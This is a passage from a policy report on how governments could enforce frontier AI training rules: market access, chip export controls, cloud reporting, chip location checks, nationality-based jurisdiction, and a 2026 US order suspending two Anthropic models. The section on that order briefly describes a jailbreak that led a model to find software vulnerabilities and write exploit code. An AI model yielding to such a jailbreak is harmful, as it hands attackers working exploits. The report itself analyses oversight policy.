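A regulator would have reason to dislike this outcome, because the unapproved model would still exist and people could steal or misuse it. The regulator could respond by refusing every model from a developer that trains any frontier model without approval, even one that never reaches the regulated market. That would give the regulator much more influence over training abroad, but it would be harder to defend under trade law, because the condition would concern the developer's overall conduct rather than the product on sale.

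### Where do developers earn their money?

Anthropic offers the best recent figures for a company that does little besides frontier AI. It filed the prospectus for its stock market listing, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October, a month after reports on a confidential version appeared. According to one of those reports, Chinese financial news site 东方财富网's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), about a third of the company's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States. Total revenue that year was $4.585 billion, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, so foreign markets brought in roughly $1.5 billion.

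The EU's share must be less than a third, since that figure also covers Britain, Japan, India and everywhere else. If half of the foreign revenue came from the EU, which is only a guess, its share would be about 17 percent. In the worked example, a developer with that share at stake would accept a worldwide delay of a little over four months to stay in the EU. With two thirds of its profit at stake, it would accept about 19 months to stay in the United States. An American mandate on sales could therefore require far more than a European one before Anthropic would consider leaving.

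These shares may already be out of date. *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, gives revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, more than seven times the total for 2025. A few large customers could have shifted the balance between regions in that time.

Revenue is also an imperfect guide to what a company would lose by leaving. Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of about $17 billion (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). For such a company, the annual profit in the worked example stands in for the value of future customers.

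Losing European customers would cost a developer less if it could sell their computing capacity to someone else. Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term computing at high prices in the third quarter, according to Sacra, which suggests that it was short of chips. A developer with unmet demand at home can leave a market and sell the freed capacity there, so withdrawal costs it little. If demand weakens, it still has to pay for the data centres it has committed to, so every market becomes harder to give up. Developers may therefore be more willing to comply after the AI boom than during it.

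Anthropic's customers and distributors make leaving more expensive than the European share of revenue suggests. Customers that each spent at least $100,000 over the year to September 2026 provided 74 percent of Anthropic's revenue. Many of them are presumably multinational companies that want the same model in every office, and one that could not use Claude in Frankfurt might choose a competitor for New York as well. Amazon, Google and other distributors handled about 47 percent of Anthropic's sales in 2025, and the two cloud companies would not want to lose a leading model from their European catalogues.

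Google and Meta have much more business in Europe to protect, most of it advertising. According to their 2024 annual reports, Google's parent company, Alphabet, earned 29 percent of its revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and Meta earned about 23 percent of its revenue in Europe. If the Commission based a fine under the AI Act on the whole group's turnover, the maximum for Alphabet would be about $10 billion. Withdrawing a model would not protect the rest of that business from European regulators, because both companies would still be selling advertising there.

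## Can chips, clouds and data centres be used to enforce training rules?

Governments can use computing hardware to find large training runs and to cut off developers that break the rules, but they can learn little from it about whether a model is safe. The United States has the most power to do this because nearly all advanced AI chips depend on American designs, tools or software. It has used that power mainly to keep chips from China and other rivals. No government yet makes safe training a condition of getting chips.

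### Few companies can make the chips

A developer that moves its training abroad still needs tens of thousands of advanced chips there. A data centre of that size is hard to hide, since it can draw as much power as a city and shows up in satellite images. The chips also come from very few companies. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, while each item on the list of nuclear goods that supplier countries control has between 6 and 59 worldwide (Belfield 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*).

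| Step | Leading companies | Government with direct authority |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google | United States |
| Machines that print the circuits | ASML | Netherlands |
| Other production machines | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan |
| Manufacture | TSMC | Taiwan |
| High-speed memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
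| Data centres | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and others | Host country |

Each of these governments could attach conditions to what its companies sell, but some of those companies are much further removed from AI training than others. ASML sells machines to chip factories and has no dealings with most AI developers. If the Netherlands withheld a machine from TSMC because one developer had trained a model unsafely, all of TSMC's customers would suffer, probably years later. By contrast, a condition on finished chips can target a single buyer.

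The United States also claims authority over chips made abroad. Under its foreign direct product rule, a foreign-made item falls under US export law if it was made with certain American technology or software, or in a factory whose essential equipment was made with them. Nearly every factory that can make advanced AI chips meets this test. A chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan can therefore need an American licence to go to Malaysia, even if it never enters the United States.

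Foreign companies take the rule seriously. In 2020 the United States extended it to chips designed by the Chinese company Huawei, and within months TSMC stopped supplying Huawei, one of its largest customers. Unlike the carmakers, which obeyed American rules to reach American buyers, TSMC obeyed because it couldn't run its factories without American suppliers. But the cut-off was not complete. In 2024 analysts found that TSMC had made part of a Huawei AI chip, apparently after another company placed the order.

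Export law covers shipments to other countries and transfers within them. It doesn't cover chip sales to an American company's data centre in Texas, so the government would need a different law to make such sales conditional on safe training. Export law could still support a domestic safety mandate by covering foreign sites that a rule on domestic training would miss.

### The diffusion rule and what replaced it

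The Biden administration came closest to a worldwide system for allocating chips with its AI diffusion rule of January 2025, which put countries into three tiers (Caputo 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). Close allies could import chips freely, and rivals such as China effectively couldn't import any. Most other countries had a quota of about 50,000 advanced chips, which buyers could exceed if they met strict security requirements.

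The diffusion rule would also have limited relocation. A large cloud company that wanted general permission to build abroad would have had to keep at least three quarters of its AI computing power in the United States and allied countries, and no more than 7 percent in any other single country. An American cloud company would also have had to keep at least half in the United States. These conditions covered the location and security of the chips, so a company could have met them while training any model it liked.

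The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, after protests from industry and allied governments. It promised a replacement but first negotiated with individual countries, including the UAE. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, formally repealed most of the rule only in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

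The new rule took effect on 19 November and has no quotas. It adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand to the countries for which exporters need a licence. They also need a licence for any country if they know a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. BIS (2026) described the aim as stopping companies from using remote access to get round limits on physical shipments.

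The threshold for "significant" is low compared with a frontier training run. BIS sets it at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

12,000,000 ÷ (989 × 16) ≈ 760 chips

At the rate used throughout this report, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. Chinese engineers used 300 servers in Malaysia in 2025. If each server held eight H100s, the total would have been 2,400, about three times the 760-chip threshold, and the data centre's owner would now need a licence to obtain chips for the engineers.

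BIS gave data centres that already exceed the threshold 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". It can't easily take back chips in a foreign building, but it can threaten to block the owner's next order. That threat is serious for a cloud company that must keep buying new chips to stay competitive.

The rule does little to stop an American developer from leaving to avoid a safety mandate. Chips for the five added countries need no licence if a qualifying company headquartered in America will receive or use them. The exporter has to report the transaction, so BIS would learn that the chips had gone to Malaysia, but the developer wouldn't have to tell BIS anything about the model. A government that wanted to discourage relocation could add safety conditions to this exemption.

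Congress may soon enact further chip controls. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that House and Senate leaders have agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access. The Chip Security Act would require checks on chips sent abroad, and the MATCH Act would restrict chipmaking machines. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, endorsed the measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). None of the three bills had become law by 4 December.

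### Four proposals

Researchers and legislators have proposed several ways of using hardware to oversee AI. The table gives their status in early December 2026.

| Proposal | Who would act | What they would observe | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud reporting | Cloud companies | Who rents chips, how many, and probably whether they are training a model | American proposal for foreign customers, never finalised before the order behind it was revoked |
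| Data centre licences | Data centre owners and a regulator | The number of chips and how heavily they are used | In force for some exports, based on the customer's country; an idea for safety |
| Chips in exchange for safety rules | Exporting governments and an international agency | Whether the importing country supervises its developers | Idea |
| Location checks | Chipmakers, exporters and chip owners | Where a chip is | Bill in Congress; Nvidia has announced its own requirement |

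### What could cloud companies report?

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes duties for companies that provide computing power to AI developers, similar to banks' duties to check who their customers are and report suspicious transfers. The companies would protect models from theft, keep records, check some of what customers tell regulators, and in some cases refuse service.

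A cloud company already has much of the information needed to enforce training rules because it bills customers for the chips they use. A customer that rents 30,000 H100s for 100 days has enough computing power to reach 10²⁶ operations. Billing records don't show whether the customer is training a model or answering users, but technical data may. During training, thousands of chips exchange corrections to the model at regular intervals, which leaves a pattern in network traffic and power use. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably use such data to recognise a large training run without reading the customer's code.

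The same data wouldn't show what text the model learned from or whether the developer had tested it for dangerous abilities. To check either, the provider would need direct access to the developer's code and data. Heim and colleagues suggest that a technique called confidential computing might one day let developers prove such facts without revealing trade secrets, but it needs more research.

Cloud reports are still useful for enforcing a safety mandate because they can reveal undeclared training runs, which regulators can't find by repeating part of a declared run. If a report shows a large run with no matching safety assessment, the regulator can ask the developer for the assessment while there is time to stop the training.

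President Biden's 2023 executive order told the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies identify foreign customers and report those that trained highly capable models. Commerce proposed a rule in January 2024 but had not finalised it when President Trump revoked the order a year later. Heim and colleagues wanted the government to extend the scheme to domestic customers. California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have covered domestic customers of companies operating large computing clusters within the state's jurisdiction, and required those companies to be able to shut down a customer's computing.

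Nvidia reportedly already asks for some of this information. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that smaller cloud companies must name their customers and each customer's needs before Nvidia allocates them any chips. Nvidia declined to comment. A company that controls a scarce product can evidently demand this without a safety law, but it has commercial reasons for asking and no duty to share the answers with a safety regulator.

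### Licences for large data centres

Licensing large concentrations of chips would let a regulator refuse them to an owner or developer that didn't follow safety rules. The 2023 executive order included a weaker version, requiring companies to report clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. That is roughly 100,000 H100s at top speed, so several sites outside the United States would now be large enough to meet the threshold.

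Belfield proposes adding stricter duties in stages. Developers would first notify the government of planned training runs, and later submit a risk assessment or wait for approval. They might have to present a safety case (a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe), as nuclear power plant operators do. A company that refused to take part could not accumulate enough chips for a frontier run.

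Auditors would receive anonymised reports on how the largest data centres use their chips. Belfield describes one method in which an auditor sends a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing. Inspectors could then visit the site and compare the chips there with the reports.

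Under this system, the evidence of safety would still come from the developer's documents and from tests of the model. The licence would add a strong penalty for not providing this evidence, because losing access to the chips would end the run.

### Chips in exchange for safety rules

Belfield would extend the same bargain to whole countries. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would certify each country's system for supervising its frontier developers. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", only countries with a certified system could import the most advanced chips. This arrangement is based on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which helps countries obtain civilian nuclear technology if they accept international safeguards.

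The first steps would be to give every advanced chip a unique identity and enter it in a registry. Exporters and buyers would record each change of ownership, and auditors would check random samples. These records would help the agency detect chips that had gone to a country outside the agreement. Security features built into the chips could follow.

Of the four proposals, this would do the most to prevent relocation. A developer that left the United States to avoid a safety mandate would find similar rules in every country where it could buy enough new chips. It would also be the hardest to set up, because governments would have to agree on what counts as adequate supervision.

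Nuclear trade shows one weakness of such bargains. Canada gave India a research reactor for peaceful use, and India used plutonium from it in a nuclear test in 1974. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India but couldn't take back what it had already supplied. A country that broke a chip agreement could likewise keep using the chips it had. Those chips would fall behind newer ones within a few years, so the threat of a cutoff would work best against countries that wanted to stay near the frontier.

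### Checking where chips are

Export conditions only work if chips stay where their owners say they are. More than 450,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, according to one estimate reported in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Such estimates are very uncertain because they are based on the smuggling schemes that investigators have uncovered.

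CSET's researchers compared five ways to check a chip's location: inspecting it on site, having the owner mail it in, having the owner show it on video, keeping a software inventory, and locating it remotely. They judged that only on-site inspections and one remote method, based on signal timing, were accurate and secure enough. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing in any of them.

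The timing method relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the reply arrives after four milliseconds, the chip can be at most 400 kilometres away by fibre. Someone could delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but couldn't make the signal travel faster than light. The result can be trusted only if the chip can also reliably prove its identity.

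Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that CSET puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not always enough to distinguish southern Johor from Singapore. Even a perfectly accurate check would not show what the chip was computing. Location checks could help enforce a rule that depends on where training takes place, but only alongside other evidence that training was happening there.

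The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a way to check whether exported chips have gone to prohibited destinations. Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the March version of the bill would let the department choose periodic audits instead of timing checks, and would not require the audits to be unannounced. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sensible because an owner who knows when inspectors are coming has time to prepare.

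The chip industry disputes whether tracking is practical. Its American trade association called the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia privately told him it could meet them, according to *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (Newsroom America, 2026). Nvidia did not confirm this. On 30 November, it announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software to help combat smuggling (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*), but it gave no start date.

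### Do compute thresholds still cover the right models?

Hardware controls are most useful if dangerous abilities require a lot of computing power. Caputo argued in January 2025 that this was becoming less true. Developers were reportedly disappointed with the latest gains from larger runs of pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training. But they were making progress with "reasoning" models, which do more computation while answering a question. A law that counts only training compute could miss abilities gained this way.

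Pretraining has continued to improve since then, so it had not stalled permanently. But better methods weaken compute thresholds even if larger runs still produce better models. Suppose a certain ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, and improved methods halve that amount every year. A developer that wants to finish in 100 days needs about 29,000 H100s now but only 3,600 in three years. By then, the run would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just above the EU's threshold and far below California's.

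Regulators have reasons both to raise and to lower a compute threshold. Belfield expects it to rise over time so that it keeps covering only a few frontier developers. But as training becomes more efficient, a model below the new threshold may have the abilities that justified the old one. Hardware controls can give a government early notice of the most capable models and some time to prepare before smaller developers catch up. They are much less suited to keeping a particular ability out of reach permanently.

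Legislators can add a test of what the model can do. An early version of SB 1047 also covered models expected to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. The final version dropped this test and excluded runs that cost $100 million or less, as *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* recounts. As computing became cheaper, more runs of a given size would have fallen below that cost and outside the bill. The EU kept a test based on abilities, and the Commission can also change the EU's compute threshold. But a model can't be tested before it is trained, so a duty that applies before training still has to be based on compute or another forecast of the model's abilities.

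The newer methods also need chips. In reinforcement learning, a common later stage of training, a model produces many answers and learns from the ones that score well. Reasoning runs on the same kind of hardware. A regulator monitoring chips would still see heavy use, but might have trouble telling whether a model is generating practice answers or serving customers. This would probably make the cloud data that Heim and colleagues want to use harder to interpret.

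### Chips from China

China is building its own chips, which reduces the leverage of countries that control the current supply. So far these chips are less efficient. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger gets about 40 percent as much computing power per megawatt as the Nusajaya site in Malaysia. China can partly compensate by building more data centres, but its factories have trouble producing enough advanced chips without ASML's best machines. The MATCH Act would tighten that constraint by restricting the sale and servicing of further equipment.

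American controls also create demand for Chinese chips. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, so Chinese AI companies that would have bought its chips have more reason to support a domestic supplier. Over time, a policy that cuts off foreign developers can help create a supply of chips outside its reach. How quickly this happens depends on whether Chinese factories can overcome their shortage of equipment, and forecasts differ widely.

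The problem is less immediate for relocation from the United States. An American developer that moved abroad would need a very large number of chips, and Huawei can hardly meet demand in China. BIS also warned in 2025 that using Huawei's advanced AI chips anywhere could break American export law. For the next few years, a relocated developer would probably still depend on chips designed by Nvidia or another American company. A Chinese developer can train without American chips, though at greater cost.

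### Retaliation and the need for allies

When Congress moved to include the three chip bills in the defence package in July 2026, China denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China has also shown that it can retaliate with similar controls. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export many products containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. The requirement closely resembled the American foreign direct product rule. After the two countries' presidents met, China suspended the measure for a year, and the United States suspended an extension of its own export controls.

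Allies also have their own interests. ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its revenue in 2026. The MATCH Act would give partner governments 150 days to align their controls with American ones, and its sponsors have already softened the rules on servicing machines. Protests from allies helped end the diffusion rule, which placed no requirements on how they regulated AI companies. They would probably object more strongly if Washington used their need for chips to make them change their safety laws.

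Washington would find it especially hard to ask for this because it has no safety mandate of its own. Belfield's proposal avoids this problem by applying the same certification to every member. Such an agreement could also protect a country with a safety mandate from pressure by a chip supplier. At present, a supplier can use chip access to discourage regulation, as when President Trump threatened chip restrictions against countries whose digital rules he disliked.

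Importing countries may accept some conditions if they get enough in return. The UAE promised to align its security rules with American ones as part of the 2025 agreement on its AI campus. But such a country gives up little by preventing smuggling. It would be much less willing to accept a rule that might delay its own models for months, especially if a rival supplier made no such demand.

### Could the cloud companies move too?

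A developer that wants to avoid cloud reporting could rent computing power from a company in a country that doesn't require it. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme depends on several countries adopting it, because AI work could otherwise move elsewhere. If the rules for American cloud companies are strict, customers could also switch to foreign competitors, including customers such as governments that don't want Washington to know how they use computing power.

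A cloud provider that moved to a country outside the scheme would still need new chips, and the exporting government could make reporting a condition of the sale. This would work less well for chips the provider already owns, or for sales in countries where exporters need no licence. The condition would therefore work best while providers are expanding quickly and have few alternatives to American designs.

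Some developers, such as Google, train models in their own data centres, and a law that covered only commercial cloud services would miss them. Heim and colleagues therefore want the duties to apply to computing power that a company provides to itself. A developer might also divide its work among several providers, so that each saw only part of it. BIS has dealt with a similar problem by counting linked data centres together, but a safety regulator would need providers in different countries to share their records.

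## Can a government bind its own AI companies wherever they operate?

A government can regulate a company based in its territory even when the company works abroad, so an American developer that trains a model in Malaysia is still subject to American law. The United States already uses this authority to prohibit its companies from paying bribes abroad and to restrict their foreign investments, but no American law uses it to require safe training. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from using two models, and within hours the models were unavailable to everyone worldwide.

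### How far does nationality reach?

International law generally lets a state regulate its own nationals anywhere, and a company normally has the nationality of the country under whose law it is incorporated. Some countries also treat companies managed from their territory as nationals. Two governments can therefore have a claim on the same developer. Google DeepMind, for example, is based in London, but its parent company, Alphabet, is American.

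The US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 makes it a crime for an American company to bribe a foreign official. Since 1998 it has applied even if every meeting and payment takes place abroad. A safety mandate built the same way would cover an American company's training run in Johor or Abu Dhabi, whether or not the company sold the model in the United States.

Congress would have to make clear in the law that it applies abroad, because courts presume that federal laws, like California's, don't apply outside their borders unless the legislature clearly intended otherwise. In 1991 the Supreme Court ruled that an American working in Saudi Arabia for an American company could not sue it under the federal law against job discrimination. Congress amended the law the same year to protect Americans working abroad for American companies or for foreign companies they control, except where complying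 would break the host country's law.

A government that tries to bind its companies' foreign subsidiaries can come into serious conflict with the host government. In 1982 President Reagan tried to stop a Soviet gas pipeline by extending export controls to American companies' foreign subsidiaries. Dresser Industries of Dallas had a French subsidiary with a contract to supply compressors, and the French government ordered the subsidiary to deliver them. The subsidiary complied, and the United States cut it off from American goods and technology. Reagan dropped the controls that November, after months of protest from European allies. A developer that trained a model through a foreign subsidiary could face the same conflict if the host government wanted the model finished.

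A rule tied to nationality burdens a country's own companies more than their foreign rivals. President Trump gave this as a reason for pausing enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act in February 2025, and the Justice Department resumed enforcement four months later under narrower guidelines. An American mandate that delayed OpenAI but not DeepSeek would draw the same complaint, unless it also covered foreign models sold in the United States.

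### An investment rule that counts FLOP

One American rule already combines nationality with a compute threshold. The Treasury bars American citizens, permanent residents and companies, wherever they are, from investing in a Chinese company that develops a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10²⁴ if the training data are mainly biological sequences such as DNA. For models below those thresholds but above 10²³ FLOP, investors generally have to notify the Treasury. An American parent company must also take all reasonable steps to stop foreign companies it controls from making a prohibited investment. These limits may have contributed to Manus's move to Singapore. Congress wrote a version of them into law in December 2025.

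The rule covers new businesses as well as purchases of shares. An American developer therefore can't set up a subsidiary in China to train a frontier model, though it can set one up in Malaysia or the UAE. Congress could turn this into a rule against relocation by extending it to every country that lacks an adequate safety law. Officials would then have to distinguish sites meant for training from those meant for serving local users, which is difficult because both can use the same chips.

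### Regulating the developer instead of each model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) proposed that a law on frontier AI should apply to large developers rather than to particular models or uses. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. Dean Ball later became a White House adviser on AI.

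Like Caputo, they argue that compute thresholds miss capable reasoning models. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, outperformed many larger ones in mathematics and coding but would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold in California's SB 1047. Some dangers also have little to do with any single model, such as a developer letting a rival government steal a valuable training method or failing to notice a saboteur on its staff.

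Ball and Ramakrishnan compare developers to banks. American law regulates banks largely as institutions because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. The law can concentrate on the product when regulating medicines, since a drug doesn't normally become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on how strict developers' duties should be. These could range from publishing information to constant inspections like those at nuclear plants.

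The paper doesn't discuss training abroad, but a developer could hardly avoid its threshold by moving a run. In the earlier cost example, the run alone exceeded the threshold at $1.2 billion at home, and moving it raised the direct cost to about $1.73 billion. If the law required an independent audit before any large run, the developer would need one whether it trained in Johor or Texas. The duties could also cover a model that the company keeps for internal use, which a rule on sales might not cover.

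If an American company moved a training run abroad, US officials would need the host government's consent to enter the data centre. But an American court could still order the company to produce records it controls, including records kept abroad, and officials could question the managers who planned the run. The US government would therefore know far more about an American company's run in Malaysia than the EU could learn about one in Texas.

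A developer might split its spending among several companies so that none reached $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat companies under common control as one, and that such splitting would be obvious in an industry with so few large developers. That seems right for subsidiaries. An independent foreign company that trained a model and licensed it to the American one would be harder to deal with. The sample wording also has no nationality test, so Congress would have to add one.

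### Eighteen days in June

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a voluntary review of the most capable models before release. The order asks leading developers to share these models with the government for a cybersecurity review, according to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Anthropic was already doing something similar. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it had spent the weeks before the launch testing the model's safeguards with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers.

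Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations to use in defending computer systems.

At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to have a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

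The government was concerned about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked this technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

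On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos to some American organisations. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models four days later, and Fable came back worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic committed to give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry standard. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

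### Is using a model an export?

Commerce did not publish its letter, so lawyers at first had to infer the legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggested the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department privately "inform" a company that it needs a licence for a particular activity. Commerce had often sent such "is informed" letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never with such breadth. Bloomberg published the Anthropic letter on 16 June, and it was indeed of this type, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

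Commerce relied on two provisions. One concerns military intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, which is an odd basis for an order covering foreigners from every country. The other allows temporary controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

It is harder to say whether Anthropic exports anything when a person in Paris types a question and receives an answer. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes three things the government might control. The weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself, but ordinary users never receive them. Some answers might also qualify if they contain information needed to build a controlled item such as a cyberweapon. Commerce claimed the third kind of control, over any use of the model, which has the weakest support.

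American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But a deemed export requires a release of the technology, and the Harvard essay notes that Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The department could respond that foreign developers can copy a model's abilities by training on its outputs. The essay disputes this because the rules don't treat sharing a finished program as a deemed export of its source code, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct that code from the program. In January the House passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law didn't cover it.

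Legion, an Anthropic customer that makes litigation software, sued the government on 23 June, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which removed the most pressing reason for a court to decide the question.

These doubts matter less for relocation than for access, because the letter also covered sending or taking the models out of the United States. A developer that copies its weights to a data centre abroad is exporting them in the ordinary sense, so the government's legal position is strongest against a company that tries to leave with a finished model. It is weaker if the company trains a new model abroad, although American code and methods used in the training might still need a licence.

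### Why did the government act?

Officials presented the order as a safety measure. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Bracy recounts that a senior official told Politico the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor. In its tests, weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, could write the same demonstration. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, and DW later counted more than 170 signatories. The signatories argued that Anthropic's models were good at finding software flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the order took the models away from the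 people defending computer systems.

Others suspected a political motive. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. According to Gizmodo, Lutnick did not mention cybersecurity in his letter. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

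The administration also asked OpenAI to hold back its GPT-5.6 model. This weakens the idea that officials only wanted to punish Anthropic, though Anthropic received an order rather than a request. Officials also lifted the controls once Anthropic had blocked the technique, which is consistent with real concern about the jailbreak. But if Anthropic's tests are right, the jailbreak was a poor reason to withdraw a model worldwide. Officials may well have believed the danger was serious and also been less patient with a company they disliked.

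### Austria offers Anthropic a home

The European Commission responded on 14 June, saying that it was assessing the practical effects and that such measures should not discriminate against partners, according to Reuters' *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*. The next day Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to News.at's German-language report *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle* (2026). The Commission also held talks with Washington about restoring access.

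Austria wanted to go further, and its state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, wrote to Virkkunen proposing that the EU explore "the strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic within the European Union". He suggested offering the company legal certainty, market access and capital. The Next Web's *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (2026) notes that he did not say whether he meant a subsidiary, a stake in the company or local data storage, and that he expected people to doubt the plan was feasible.

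Little seems to have come of the proposal, and Anthropic kept its headquarters in San Francisco. The Commission had not replied publicly by 29 June, and the United States lifted the controls the following day. The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe* had called Anthropic's acceptance unlikely, citing the company's patriotism and possible retaliation by President Trump.

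Some European complaints continued after the controls ended. On 1 July the Commission confirmed that the EU's cybersecurity agency still had no access to Mythos, despite an invitation from Anthropic, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). Two weeks later Anthropic sent a member of its technical staff to a hearing in the European Parliament instead of the policy chief the committee had invited. White, in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*, quotes a Dutch MEP as concluding that "Anthropic doesn't care about Europe". By the time of the hearing, the Commission had launched a plan on AI and cybersecurity that includes a blueprint for organising access to such models.

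### Control over access, but not over training

European regulators can keep a model off the European market, but they can't switch it off in Brazil. The American order did so in an evening because the people who controlled the servers worked for a company that could not risk disobeying. The Commerce Department didn't need to find foreign users or get another government's help.

The order did not stop Anthropic from training new models, or its American employees from using Fable and Mythos inside the company. A mandate on training would be much harder to enforce than this order, because outsiders can see that a chatbot has gone offline but can't see how its developer trained it.

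Commerce also had no published standard for Anthropic to meet. Taking part in the government's tests before the launch had not protected the company. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent process set out in law. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed such a power in an essay earlier that month and, according to Rozenshtein, had also asked in it for protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. An order written in a hurry can hold back one model for a few weeks, but other developers learn little from it about what to change when they train the next one.

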